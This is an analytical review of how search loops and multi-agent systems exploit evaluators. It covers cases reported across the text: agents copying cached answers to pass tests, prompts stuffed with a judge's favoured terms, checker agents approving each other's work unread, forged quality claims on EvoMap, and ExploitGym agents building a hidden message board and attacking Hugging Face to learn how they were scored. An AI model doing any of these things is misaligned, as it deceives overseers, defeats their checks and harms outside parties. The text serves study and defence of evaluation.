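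A constant rating can have a lower average error than a judge that ranks programs correctly. Suppose experts rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a judge rates them 3, 4, 4 and 5. The judge ranks them correctly but is always one point too generous, so its average error is 1. Rating every program 3 gives no information about them, but the average error is only 0.5. Wahi could have found this weakness in advance by scoring a constant rating, much as Weimer advised developers to ask whether an empty program could pass their tests.

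The contract-analysis agents cheated more directly. In early runs they could read files, and their working directories still held the results of previous evaluations. An agent would list its directory, open the result files and copy out the expected answer for the current case. One wrote in its reasoning, "We will output this exact string." Runs with this exploit passed all 47 cases. After Wahi deleted the old results and removed the file tools, the pass rate fell to 68.1% (32 cases). On five other sets, exploited runs also scored 100%, compared with 35.3% to 88.9% for clean runs.

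Some of that difference may come from the agent losing its tools rather than its access to the answers. In one tool-free setup, four cases timed out because the prompt still included an instruction to read a reference file first. Deleting the old results but keeping the tools would have been a fairer comparison. The exploited scores were still useless for a prompt search, because a good prompt and a bad one would both have scored 100%.

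The third failure began with a wrong label. A program converted human reviewers' decisions into reference answers by searching each record for a particular string. If the string was missing, the program labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. It gave this label to an agreement that lacked tax clauses mandatory in its jurisdiction. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the label and marked the report as a false alarm. To fix the supposed false alarm, the optimising model deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the agent's score but made its work worse.

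This failure and the gutted rubric both happened because a program filled in a missing value with a plausible one. If either program had stopped with an error message instead, the search would have had no false score to optimise.

### How search climbs an evaluator's errors

Wahi sorts the failures into four classes by where the error enters. (Wahi counts eleven failures but describes twelve.)

| Class | Source of the error | Example |
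|---|---|---|
| Judge bias | The judge's opinion | A judge gave 4 out of 5 to a library that silently discarded every error, and praised its error handling as defensive |
| Harness and metric failures | The software around the judge | The error handler that rated everything 3 |
| Ground-truth errors | The reference answers | The wrong label on the agreement without tax clauses |
| Reward hacking | The response of the agent or optimiser to the score | The agents that copied cached answers |

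Another case of reward hacking needed no access to files. An AI judge compared agents' explanations with those of human reviewers and gave too much weight to certain terms. The optimising model changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of those terms. The judge then accepted 80.0% of explanations, up from 23.1%, but the agent identified defects no more precisely than before.

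Wahi concludes that search exploits an evaluator's errors instead of averaging them out. When a judge grades many answers to estimate an average, its generous and harsh mistakes partly cancel. A search favours the versions that benefit from generous mistakes and builds the next round on them. The wrong tax label would have produced one wrong mark in a single evaluation, but inside the loop it led to the removal of a set of correct rules that the agent would have applied to every later contract.

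A follow-up paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), points out that this holds only for some errors. A judge that adds half a point to every answer still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting on its scores does no harm. The dangerous errors depend on something a new prompt can change, such as vocabulary.

A better judge would leave less error to exploit, but Wahi had little success improving one by rewriting its rubric. Over four rounds of tighter definitions and extra rules, the code judge's exact agreement with the reference ratings fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score, with the rubric unchanged, then raised agreement to 51.9%. Wahi takes this as a sign that constraints work better than instructions. The evidence is thin, because the final judge matched the reference rating on only three more of the 54 code repositories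 than the original did. In addition, a language model supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54, after Wahi had tuned it on 15 that engineers had rated.

### A judge that advises and checks that decide

Wahi's remedy, a system called PROCTOR, keeps the judge but does not let it make the final decision. No component both proposes a change and applies it. A Critic diagnoses why cases failed, an Optimizer drafts an edit to the prompt, and a Teacher grades the draft. These three are language models that have no tools and start fresh each round. An Orchestrator runs the tests and applies approved edits, and it is the only component that can read or write files.

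The Orchestrator first puts each draft through four mechanical checks:

- The edit adds no more than one example.
- It changes no more than two instructions, or five if the Critic has called for a larger restructuring.
- It does not tell the agent to read files, search, run commands or call outside services.
- The edited prompt still parses and asks for the same form of output.

A draft that fails any check is out, whatever the Teacher thinks of it. Let S be the current prompt, p the edit and S ⊕ p the edited prompt. M(p) is 1 if the edit passes every mechanical check and 0 if not, T(p) is 1 if the Teacher approves and 0 if not, and R is the share of training cases that the agent passes. The Orchestrator applies the edit only if

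M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1,

and then keeps it only if

R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S).

R is the weak point. In the two contract sets, an AI judge decides whether each case passes, so it still controls much of the outcome. Adding the passage of favoured terms raised the judge's score, and deleting the tax rules raised agreement with the wrong label, so both edits could satisfy the last condition. None of the mechanical checks tests for either problem, so only the Teacher could catch them, and it is also a language model grading text.

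PROCTOR also uses hidden tests. Before the search starts, the Orchestrator sets aside about a fifth of the cases and freezes the split. The Critic, Optimizer and Teacher never see the hidden cases, and the Orchestrator reads only the overall pass rate on them, not which ones failed. It raises a warning if the training score rises but the hidden score does not.

Seven of the ten sets have fewer than 20 cases, too few for PROCTOR to hold any back. In the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones, and Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim of generalisation. But 10.5 points is two cases out of 19, and rerunning an unchanged set could shift the result by one case. Hidden cases might not have exposed the favoured terms either, because the same judge grades them. Wahi notes this weakness in the follow-up paper.

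### What got past the checks

Over roughly 50 rounds, Wahi recorded 13 rejections or reversals.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to use tools | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| An agent passed a case that no honest agent could pass | 1 |

Wahi overstates what the automatic checks achieved by describing each of these as a bad promotion that did not happen. The placeholder incident is the gutted rubric, which Wahi says the selection program did promote. The two edits with too many examples may have been harmless, since the Optimizer's instructions allowed three examples while the check allowed only one. Among the edits that the mechanical checks blocked in advance, only the three about tools were clearly dangerous.

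The six edits that lowered the pass rate had satisfied both the mechanical checks and the Teacher. One of them cut a set's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the tests caught all six, which shows the value of trying an edit out instead of only reading it. This step also takes by far the most compute. In one run, the three models used about 15,000 tokens to produce and review an edit, and the tests used about 45 million. Objective hacking is harder to catch because it raises the score, whereas any search that keeps the best version would drop an edit that lowers it.

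Wahi acknowledges other gaps. Three kinds of failure have no mechanical remedy, including a judge that rates a stray semicolon as more serious than an illegal contract term. The check for tool use matches only the phrasings on its list. After a rejection, the Optimizer can revise its draft up to three times and retains the Teacher's objections, so a later draft may be a better edit or may only be more acceptable to the Teacher.

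Limiting the number of edits also does not limit how much an agent's behaviour changes, because a single line can alter everything it does. The follow-up paper illustrates this with a calculation in which a system chooses among five outputs and starts with an average true reward of 0.31. A restricted search, standing in for prompt editing, raised the true reward to 0.60 when the scorer overrated two rare outputs, but lowered it to 0.04 when the scorer overrated the most common output. The restriction helped only when the search had to move far from its starting point to reach the scorer's error.

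### Test cases that only a cheat can pass

Wahi discovered the copied answers by accident. One of the 47 contract cases had a faulty reference answer, which required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. An agent that reviewed the contracts honestly would not do that, so it could pass at most 46 cases. The runs that scored 47 had to be getting the answers from somewhere else.

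Wahi now recommends planting such a case, called a canary, in every test set. A perfect score triggers an audit before anyone trusts the result. The method works however the agent obtained the answers, so it can reveal leaks that nobody has thought of. Checking the canary itself is better than waiting for a perfect score, because an agent that copies only some of the answers might pass the canary and fail other cases.

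A canary detects leaked answers, but not a judge's bias or a faulty error handler. An agent could also fail it on purpose, though Wahi has not seen this happen. The follow-up paper adds that a pass may be a coincidence or a bug, so it should be investigated before anyone concludes that answers leaked. It also recommends leaving canaries out of the quality score, since otherwise passing them would raise the score.

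Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built the benchmark *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written descriptions, for example by changing one expected result. They told agents to follow the description, so any pass meant the agent had cheated. For the larger software tasks, they also confirmed that neither the original correct solution nor an empty one passed the altered tests. GPT-5, then a leading model, passed 76% of one set of these tasks. On a set of simpler tasks, telling GPT-5 to stop and report flawed tests reduced its cheating from 92% to 1%.

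Current models still cheat on such tasks, at very different rates. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible versions of the simpler tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. An AI judge recognised all 55 cheats in the study, while a set of fixed rules caught 27. This counts against a general preference for mechanical checks over judges. However, Wahi's loops select agents for winning the judge's approval, which Ghosh's study did not, and a judge may no longer be the better detector under that selection.

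### Google's advice to AlphaEvolve users

AlphaEvolve is a Google system that evolves programs, with language models writing the variants. According to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026), any Google Cloud customer can now use it. Customers write the scoring program themselves and run it on their own machines, so preventing hacks is largely up to them. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends several precautions:

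- Use fixed random seeds, so that a program cannot gain from a lucky draw.
- Reject code that contains forbidden operations, such as those that give access to the operating system or run text as code.
- Run each program twice on the same input and compare the outputs.
- Check the running time, because a program that finishes in microseconds has probably stored the answers.
- Keep the scoring code in a file that the model cannot see.
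- Test the winners on held-out data after the search.

Banning access to the operating system would make it much harder for a program to delete the correct answers, as a GenProg variant did. Hiding the scoring code is less reliable, since it did not stop the Darwin Gödel Machine's node 114 from gaming its score. Google publishes no figures on how well any of these precautions work.

Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* is stricter than Wahi about AI judges. It advises against using a language model's rubric directly as the score, calling it "slow, noisy, and quick to reward-hack". It suggests having experts choose the better output in many pairs, fitting a simple statistical model to their choices, and using that model as the score. The fitted model always gives the same output the same score, but a search can still over-optimise it, as happened with the reward models in *Scaling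 Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

Google's pages also give conflicting advice on how to score programs that produce wrong answers. *Quantify the optimization target* requires every program to be correct and calls this the primary defence against gaming. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, such as 0.8 for passing four tests out of five, because all-or-nothing scores give the search little information. Partial credit does help the search, but it could also let a fast program with one wrong answer outscore a slower correct one. A user could get most of both benefits by giving partial credit during the search and accepting only a final program that passes every test.

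Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* shows how to add a secondary measure safely. For a program that plays matches, it suggests the score

matches won + w × (points scored / points possible),

with w below 1. The fraction can't exceed 1, so one more win always outweighs any number of extra points. If w were 3, a program might do better by collecting points in matches it loses.

This advice suits programs whose speed, cost or accuracy another program can measure. Much of what matters in contract review can't be measured that way, so Wahi keeps the judge.

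### Whether evolved prompts reveal the hack

An evolved prompt is ordinary text, so a person might spot a hack by reading it. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested this with GEPA, an evolutionary prompt optimiser, on three tasks with flawed rewards:

- Half of a set of multiple-choice questions came with a hint at a wrong answer, and the reward went to the hinted answer.
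- Simulated users asked about delusional beliefs, and the reward favoured agreeing with users who trusted AI too much.
- A word puzzle asked the model to criticise its own solution, but the criticism could make the grader reject it.

Many of the resulting prompts described the hack openly. One told the model to choose any option marked with a black square and ignore the question. Biddulph and Carroll also trained the same model by reinforcement learning and used a monitor to look for the hack in its written reasoning. Among models that hacked often, the hack appeared more consistently in the evolved prompts than in the reasoning. Biddulph and Carroll chose hacks simple enough to need no written reasoning, which favours the prompts in this comparison.

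In most of the runs, the optimiser also had an instruction to look for hacks. For the word puzzle, the prompts from these runs disclosed the hack in 93% of the cases where the model used it, compared with 1% for the trained model's reasoning. Without that instruction, the figure for prompts was 32%, based on a single run. For the multiple-choice questions, the instruction made almost no difference.

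Knowing which hack to look for can also help whoever reviews the prompt. When Biddulph and Carroll described the puzzle hack to a language model and had it remove the related instructions from the prompt, the hacking rate fell from 47% to 25%. It fell only to 43% when they gave the model a general definition of hacking instead. The editing model left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" because it had not been told that users had asked for a critique. On the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one. Some prompts also caused hacking without describing it. One told the model to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", and the model then supported users' delusions with pseudoscience.

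Reading the prompts would have exposed some of the failures Wahi describes. A reader would have seen the placeholder in the gutted instructions, and a fixed passage stuffed with the judge's favourite terms would have looked odd. Noticing the missing tax rules would have required comparing the prompt with its previous version and knowing that the rules were correct. The copying of cached answers would probably not have appeared in any prompt, because the agents found the files on their own. Biddulph and Carroll likewise expect an evolved prompt to omit a hack that the model already uses as often as the reward favours. Wahi reconstructed the copying from logs of what the agents did.

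## Agents that raise each other's scores: paired checkers and an agent marketplace

The AI judges in Wahi's loops had nothing to gain from approving bad work. That changes when agents check each other's work, as when two coding agents review each other's patches, because each agent's score then depends partly on the other's verdict. The agents can raise their scores by doing better work, but they can also do it by approving whatever they receive. This is a form of collusion, meaning that agents coordinate to pursue a goal of their own at the expense of the one their developer gave the system.

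Agents may collude because someone instructs them to, because their rewards favour it, or without either cause. Evidence about one kind of collusion may not apply to another. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) examined detectors of collusion that read a model's internal activity. The detectors seemed almost perfect on existing benchmarks, partly because they mostly picked up the instruction to collude. A detector that depends on that instruction would be of little use against agents that were never told to collude.

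### When approving unread work pays

Suppose two agents each do a task and then check the other's work. An agent earns 10 points if its partner accepts its work. A proper check costs the checker 2 points of computing time, and 80% of the work is good enough to pass one. Approving work unread costs nothing. An agent's average earnings are then:

| | Partner checks | Partner approves unread |
|---|---|---|
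| Agent checks | 6 | 8 |
| Agent approves unread | 8 | 10 |

Each agent gains 2 points by not checking, whatever its partner does, and both earn the most points when neither checks. This harms the user, because one piece of work in five is faulty but still approved.

Suppose the operator audits a random share q of the verdicts and deducts 20 points for each unread approval it finds. Approving without reading saves an agent 2 points but loses it 20q points on average, so the break-even audit rate is 2/20, or 10%. Above that rate, an agent acting alone scores higher on average by checking.

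Two agents are harder to deter from approving work unread if each does so only as long as the other does. Each then compares the 10 − 20q points it earns by approving unread, where q is the audit rate, with the 6 it would earn if both checked. The two are equal at an audit rate of 20%. At 15%, two agents that approve unread earn 7 points each. Either could earn 8 by checking while the other did not, but the arrangement could survive between agents that meet repeatedly and can withdraw their approval.

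The break-even rate also depends on what an audit can detect. If the auditor can tell whether the approved work was faulty but not whether anyone checked it, an audit exposes only one unread approval in five, and the break-even rates rise to 50% for a lone agent and 100% for a pair. If the agents improve until 95% of their work is good, even auditing every verdict won't deter a lone agent, because the expected penalty is 1 point and skipping the check still saves 2.

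Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, give the general formula for a lone agent:

break-even audit rate = gain from misbehaving / (reward after a clean audit − reward after a failed one).

They trace the idea to the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 analysed crime as a choice in which a person weighs the gain against the probability and severity of punishment. By this formula, an operator who doubles the gap between the two rewards needs half as many audits.

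But whoever does the auditing also responds to incentives. In the model of Agarwal and colleagues, the auditor earns a reward for each catch, pays a cost for each audit, and pays a further cost if the audited agent had behaved well. Auditing stops paying once the share of good behaviour reaches

(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm).

If these amounts are 10, 1 and 2, that share is 75%. The formula does not include the agent's penalty, so at the point where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, a harsher penalty leads to fewer audits but no less misbehaviour. Agents in training might not settle at this point, so Agarwal and colleagues propose adjusting both sides' rewards during training. When they trained a small coding model and its auditor this way, invented answers fell by as much as 52%. An operator could instead fix the audit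 rate, but would then run many audits that find nothing.

### Measuring collusion as regret

An operator also needs to recognise collusion in a team whose members talk freely. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, define it by its cost to the team. Each agent in their experiments makes a choice, such as which software ticket to work on, and the team's total reward F depends on all the choices together. Let x* be the choices the team makes in normal operation. A coalition of at least two agents is Δ-collusive, for some Δ above zero, if its choices x_S, combined with the other agents' choices x_R, satisfy

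F(x*) − F(x_S, x_R) ≥ Δ.

The left side is the team's regret, the reward it lost. To model why a coalition would cause this loss, Nakamura and colleagues suppose its members maximise (1 − λ)F + λC, where C is the coalition's own objective. The members work only for the team at λ = 0 and only for the coalition at λ = 1.

The definition of Δ-collusion alone also fits two agents that are merely bad at the task. Nakamura and colleagues therefore check whether coalition members benefit more than outsiders, which incompetence alone gives no reason to expect. They calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned with a different choice while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The coalition advantage is the average regret of agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of its members. If outsiders could each have earned 5 more points and members only 1 more,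 the coalition advantage is 4.

More able agents might do better without colluding, so the researchers picked the pair at random and compared each run with one in which the pair had no private channel. They also had a language model read the messages and rate the signs of collusion from 0 to 5. A pair may look collusive in its messages, its results, or both.

Two Kimi K2 agents instructed to collude had gained little, so Nakamura and colleagues tested whether they had lacked the opportunity by letting them choose first. The pair still gained little, even though better options were available, so the agents had failed to coordinate.

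The main experiment, run on 19 models, gave two agents a private channel. One condition prompted the pair to maximise their own joint reward, and the other gave them only the ordinary task.

| Change after adding the private channel | Pair instructed to collude | No instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 15 of 19 models | 11 of 19 models |
| Collusion rating rose by at least 1 | 15 of 19 models | 2 of 19 models |

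Nakamura and colleagues write in their abstract that most models tend to collude when given a private channel, but their significance tests support only a weaker claim. The advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, close to the half expected by chance if the channel had no effect. The average rise without instruction was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. GPT-4.1 mini did show a gain across 50 runs, but the researchers had picked it for its high score in the first round of tests.

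The average collusion rating rose reliably, by 0.51, but that is a small change on a scale where 2 can still mean normal cooperation. In one of the messages that Nakamura and colleagues present as unprompted collusion, an agent suggests that the pair avoid duplicating tasks. A private channel also makes it easier for a pair to coordinate for the team's benefit, and the experiment could not fully separate this effect from that of secrecy.

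Planning to collude was a poor predictor of actual collusion. Across 19 models, the change in the collusion rating correlated with the change in coalition advantage at −0.24 without instruction and −0.14 with it. Neither correlation differs reliably from zero, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate link. Still, an operator who monitors only the messages should expect alarms about pairs that gain nothing, and may miss pairs that gain without writing anything suspicious.

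### Checkers that kept approving each other

Rewards can lead agents to collude even when nobody asks them to. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied whether such collusion stops once its cause is gone. The study used a game by Shi, Zhang and Yang, who had found collusion in 94% of runs across ten models.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, play a series of episodes and remember all of them. In each episode, each agent tests a different Python function and records whether it has a bug. Each agent then sends its partner two short messages and accepts or rejects its partner's work. The rule is that an agent may accept only if it has received its partner's complete log of tool calls. Logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and a message holds only 200, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject every time. An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept anyway.

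Both agents earn 10 points for each verdict, accept or reject, that matches whether the work was actually correct. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, calculated what this reward favours in the original game, which has more message rounds and more kinds of task. If the partner's work is correct with probability p, accepting it without evidence earns 10p points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). Agents got about 87% of their tasks right, so accepting earned an average of 8.7 points and rejecting 1.3. An agent that followed the rule and rejected work that lacked evidence was usually told afterwards that its verdict was wrong.

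After each episode the agents write private notes, which show them gradually weakening the rule. In the runs that Shi and colleagues published, 98 of 100 agents using Qwen3.6 wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log. Luo and colleagues point out that the pressure to accept grows as agents become more competent, but models respond to it very differently. On the same ten sequences of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91.5% of tasks and colluded in 82% of episodes, while Gemma 4 31B solved 86% and colluded in 14%.

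Cahyono let pairs play until both agents had accepted in two episodes, saved their histories, and resumed each history several times with one thing changed. The experiment used 15 histories from each of three models. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
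| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both agents replaced, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

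Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude in any episode, so the reward was needed to start the collusion. Most pairs that had been rewarded kept accepting even when every episode opened with a notice that rewards had ended and the rule still applied.

The results for penalties fit the break-even calculation poorly. Agents lost 10 points every time they accepted without the log, which amounts to an audit rate of 100%. If partners were right 87% of the time here too, accepting earned −1.3 points on average and rejecting earned 1.3, so an agent that maximised its reward would have stopped accepting without the log. Without an explanation, the agents may not have connected the lower reward with the missing log. But DeepSeek and Gemini mostly continued even when a message named the violation. The penalty lasted only four episodes, and a longer run might have changed more verdicts.

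Replacing one agent ended the collusion only if the reward had also stopped, and then only because the newcomer refused to accept. The agent that stayed still accepted without the log in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6 Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. When the reward continued, the newcomer soon learned to accept too. Within five episodes, both agents had accepted at least twice in 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new. For GPT-6 Luna, this happened in 15 of 30 runs with one new agent and 2 of 15 with two. DeepSeek pairs colluded so readily that keeping one old agent made no difference. Collusion also resumed in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer used a different model.

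The agents carried the behaviour in their memory, and wiping all of it ended the collusion. When Cahyono deleted only the past messages, the private notes or the reasons given for verdicts, collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part. In a small follow-up with five GPT-6 Luna histories, agents that could remember only the last five episodes stopped colluding as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. For that model, the memory of earning rewards seems to have mattered more than the memory of accepting.

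The agents might have kept accepting after the reward stopped only because they were copying their earlier verdicts. To test this, Cahyono cut each history off before the pair's first joint acceptance, so that it contained mostly rejections, and announced that a summary was now sufficient evidence. The agents accepted in 88 of the first 90 verdicts, whereas copying their earlier verdicts would have led them to keep rejecting.

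This rules out blind copying, but the comparison is uneven because the announcement gave the agents a new reason to accept, while the end of the reward gave them no new reason to doubt a convincing summary. The DeepSeek histories also contained only about two rejections each, which is hardly enough to form a habit.

A second test made honest checking possible. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now be sent, and made Bob's work faulty. Alice accepted the faulty work in 2 of 135 cases after a history of collusion, and in none of 135 after a memory wipe. Agents that accepted work out of habit would have accepted much more of it. Allowing honest checking was also the only change that ended the collusion in all three models while leaving their memories intact.

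"Collusion" may be too strong a word for some of this behaviour. Only 9 of the 45 histories began with an explicit agreement to accept, and in the rest the agents relaxed the rule separately. In another small experiment, an auditor asked GPT-6 Luna agents whether they had received the complete log, and a truthful "no" would lower the partner's score by 10 points. The colluding agents had accepted in 50 of 60 verdicts, but they gave no false answers in 60 replies to the auditor. They seem to have learned to accept a summary as good enough, rather than to protect each other. Cahyono considers this a reasonable response to a rule that nobody could satisfy, and thinks the problem is that the behaviour persisted.

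Whether collusion persists may also depend on the task. When GPT-6 Luna agents searched databases instead of testing code, the notice that rewards had ended reduced collusion to 1 episode in 25, though that result comes from only five histories. In the main experiment, Cahyono used only pairs that had colluded within ten episodes, and pairs that took longer to start colluding might stop more easily.

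### A marketplace ranked by its sellers' claims

EvoMap is a network where AI agents publish solutions to tasks and reuse one another's. It resembles an evolutionary search spread over many owners, because it scores the items agents publish, promotes those that score well and lets other agents build on them. In *Behind EvoMap*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected data on more than 1.5 million published items and 128,000 agents. Each item is either a general guide to a kind of task or a concrete solution.

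EvoMap ranks items by the score

0.35 × intrinsic quality + 0.30 × usage + 0.20 × votes + 0.15 × freshness.

Half of the ranking weight is on usage and votes, which come from other agents. But 98% of items have never been reused and 99% have no votes, so these two terms rarely distinguish items. Differences in rank come mostly from intrinsic quality. Five of its six inputs are the publisher's own claims, such as how confident it is that the solution works, and the network does not verify them.

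Publishers benefit from high scores because an item needs a score of 25 for promotion, which makes it visible to others and earns its publisher credits. Exaggerated claims raise the score without penalty, so a publisher that truthfully reports modest figures falls behind one that exaggerates. A model that sincerely overestimates its own work gets the same advantage as one that exaggerates deliberately.

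To measure the effect, Ye and colleagues registered new accounts and published paraphrased research-paper abstracts that solved nothing. They labelled the items as tests, varied only the attached claims, and published each version 30 times.

| Claims attached to the text | Average score | Share of promoted solutions it outranked |
|---|---|---|
| Least favourable | 23.9 | 1.6% |
| Typical of the network | 38.6 | 65.0% |
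| Most favourable | 40.2 | 75.3% |

The middle row is more worrying because worthless text with typical claims outranked about two-thirds of the promoted solutions, though its newness helped. Ideal claims added only 1.6 points because typical claims are already close to the best possible, and a ranking can't do much to identify good work when nearly all the reported figures are excellent.

The experiment shows that forgery works, but it didn't measure how many publishers forge. Only six promoted solutions made the most favourable claims on every point that the researchers varied. Publishers are also supposed to supply tests for their general guides, but 66.0% of the guides had none and another 18.2% had tests that would pass whatever the solution did. Ye and colleagues describe both groups as bypassing the checks, but some of those publishers may not have bothered to write proper tests, especially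 as the network promoted their items anyway.

Older reputation systems faced related attacks. In *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything*, Buhnova (2022) defines ballot-stuffing as a group boosting the reputation of bad agents by recommending them, and self-promotion as a single agent recommending itself. The forgery on EvoMap is self-promotion, since it needs no accomplice and no votes. Ye and colleagues did not test ballot-stuffing, which would require agents to vote for each other's work. But almost nothing on EvoMap has any votes, so a small group could probably stand out easily.

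The two attacks corrupt different evidence. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2025) distinguishes trustworthiness, the quality an agent actually has, from reputation, other people's collective view of it. Ballot-stuffing makes reputation a bad guide to trustworthiness. EvoMap's ranking hardly measures reputation, because few agents have used or rated anything.

In one anecdote from EvoMap, an operator wrote in an online community that earning credits in bulk takes two AIs, one to claim tasks and generate solutions and the other to review and publish them. If the account is true, a person set up the arrangement to earn credits, so it is not evidence that agents collude unprompted.

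### What the remedies cost

A checker is independent only if it gains nothing from the approval. In Cahyono's game, a new agent from another developer's model rejected at first, but it shared the same rewards and usually came to approve. Using a different model is therefore no substitute for rewarding the checker differently, though a checker built from the same model as the agent has its own problems. Starting each check with a blank memory would also have prevented the collusion, which built up over several episodes, but the checker would then forget everything useful it had learned about the project.

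Audits worked well against instructed collusion in one of Nakamura and colleagues' experiments. A language model read the pair's private messages and reported any coordination to the whole team, which cut the coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42 over 40 paired runs. Reading every message costs money, however. The auditor's instructions were also to flag any private agreement about who would take which task, harmful or not, so in a team that benefits from such agreements, the audit would suppress useful coordination too.

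Telling agents they will be audited is easier than auditing them, but it may achieve little. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested warnings on agents that make market decisions. Warning them that their behaviour or thoughts would be monitored generally reduced collusion only slightly. When agents had an implicit prompt to collude, warning them that their thoughts would be monitored significantly increased collusion.

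Penalising bad approvals has a cost that grows with the agents' skill. Luo and colleagues consider a reward of 1 point for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, with an extra penalty λ for accepting faulty work. Accepting without evidence still pays unless λ is greater than

(4p − 2) / (1 − p).

The penalty must exceed about 11 points for partners that are right 87% of the time, 36 points at 95%, and 196 points at 99%. A developer would have to keep raising the penalty as the agents improved, and rare mistakes would come to dominate the training.

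Luo and colleagues instead reward the evidence behind a verdict. If the complete log has arrived, a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. If it hasn't, rejecting earns nothing and accepting loses 1 point, even if the work turns out to be correct. They trained a Qwen model on 192 short games with this reward, and collusion in new games fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0%. The model solved about as many of its own tasks as before. When paired with an untrained partner, it accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position.

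This method needs a program outside the agents' control that can recognise the evidence. Such a program can easily check whether a log arrived intact, but checking a claim that a contract review was thorough is much harder. The trained model also follows a bad rule as closely as a good one. When no log can arrive, it rejects nearly everything, even though the large majority of the work is correct. Repairing the channel, as Cahyono did, lets the agents follow the rule and pass good work, but someone first has to notice that the rule was impossible to follow.

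Ye and colleagues suggest that EvoMap replace reported outcomes with verified ones by comparing claimed changes with a project's version history and running the tests. This would require publishers to upload histories they can now keep private, and the network to run strangers' code safely on a very large scale.

Running a test also doesn't help if the test is empty. Ye and colleagues found some empty tests by running them without the solution, since a test that still passes can't be checking the solution. Weimer's question about whether an empty program could pass works the same way. A test that fails without the solution may still be poor, so the network would also need someone other than the publisher to write the test.

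## Groups of agents that share ways to cheat

Agents on EvoMap can read and reuse each other's work. When agents can do this, a way of cheating can spread as easily as a good solution, even if the agents never agree to cheat. In July 2026, hundreds of agents at OpenAI shared ways to cheat during a test in which each was supposed to work alone.

### The ExploitGym incident

ExploitGym is a benchmark that measures how well agents can hack software. In each task, the agent must use a specified flaw in a program to obtain a secret string, called the flag. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw gives no access to the flag.

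The main outside investigation of what happened is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages and built an unauthorised message board. In about five days, the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

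Most of the attackers seem to have wanted to learn how the test was scored. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the flaw. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag the wrong way. They hoped to find details of the scorer at Hugging Face. METR had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as seeking the scorer or information about it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels closely.

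The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, they acted for days on what they believed the grader rewarded. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested also acted on what it believed its grader rewarded.

Some agents also risked their own scores to inform others. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it normally can't learn how the scorer works. Several agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had submitted, even though a mistake could have made them fail. Others volunteered to disable the program they needed for their own task, to test whether an easier one would replace it.

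This was less generous than it sounds, because many of the volunteers had little to lose. Some had almost used up their budgets, and others had already seen the flag and thought this would disqualify them. One agent that had seen the flag still had a very large budget, but gave in to pressure from the others after reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that first proposed reporting back on the scorer removed its own reporting code minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk of failing too high.

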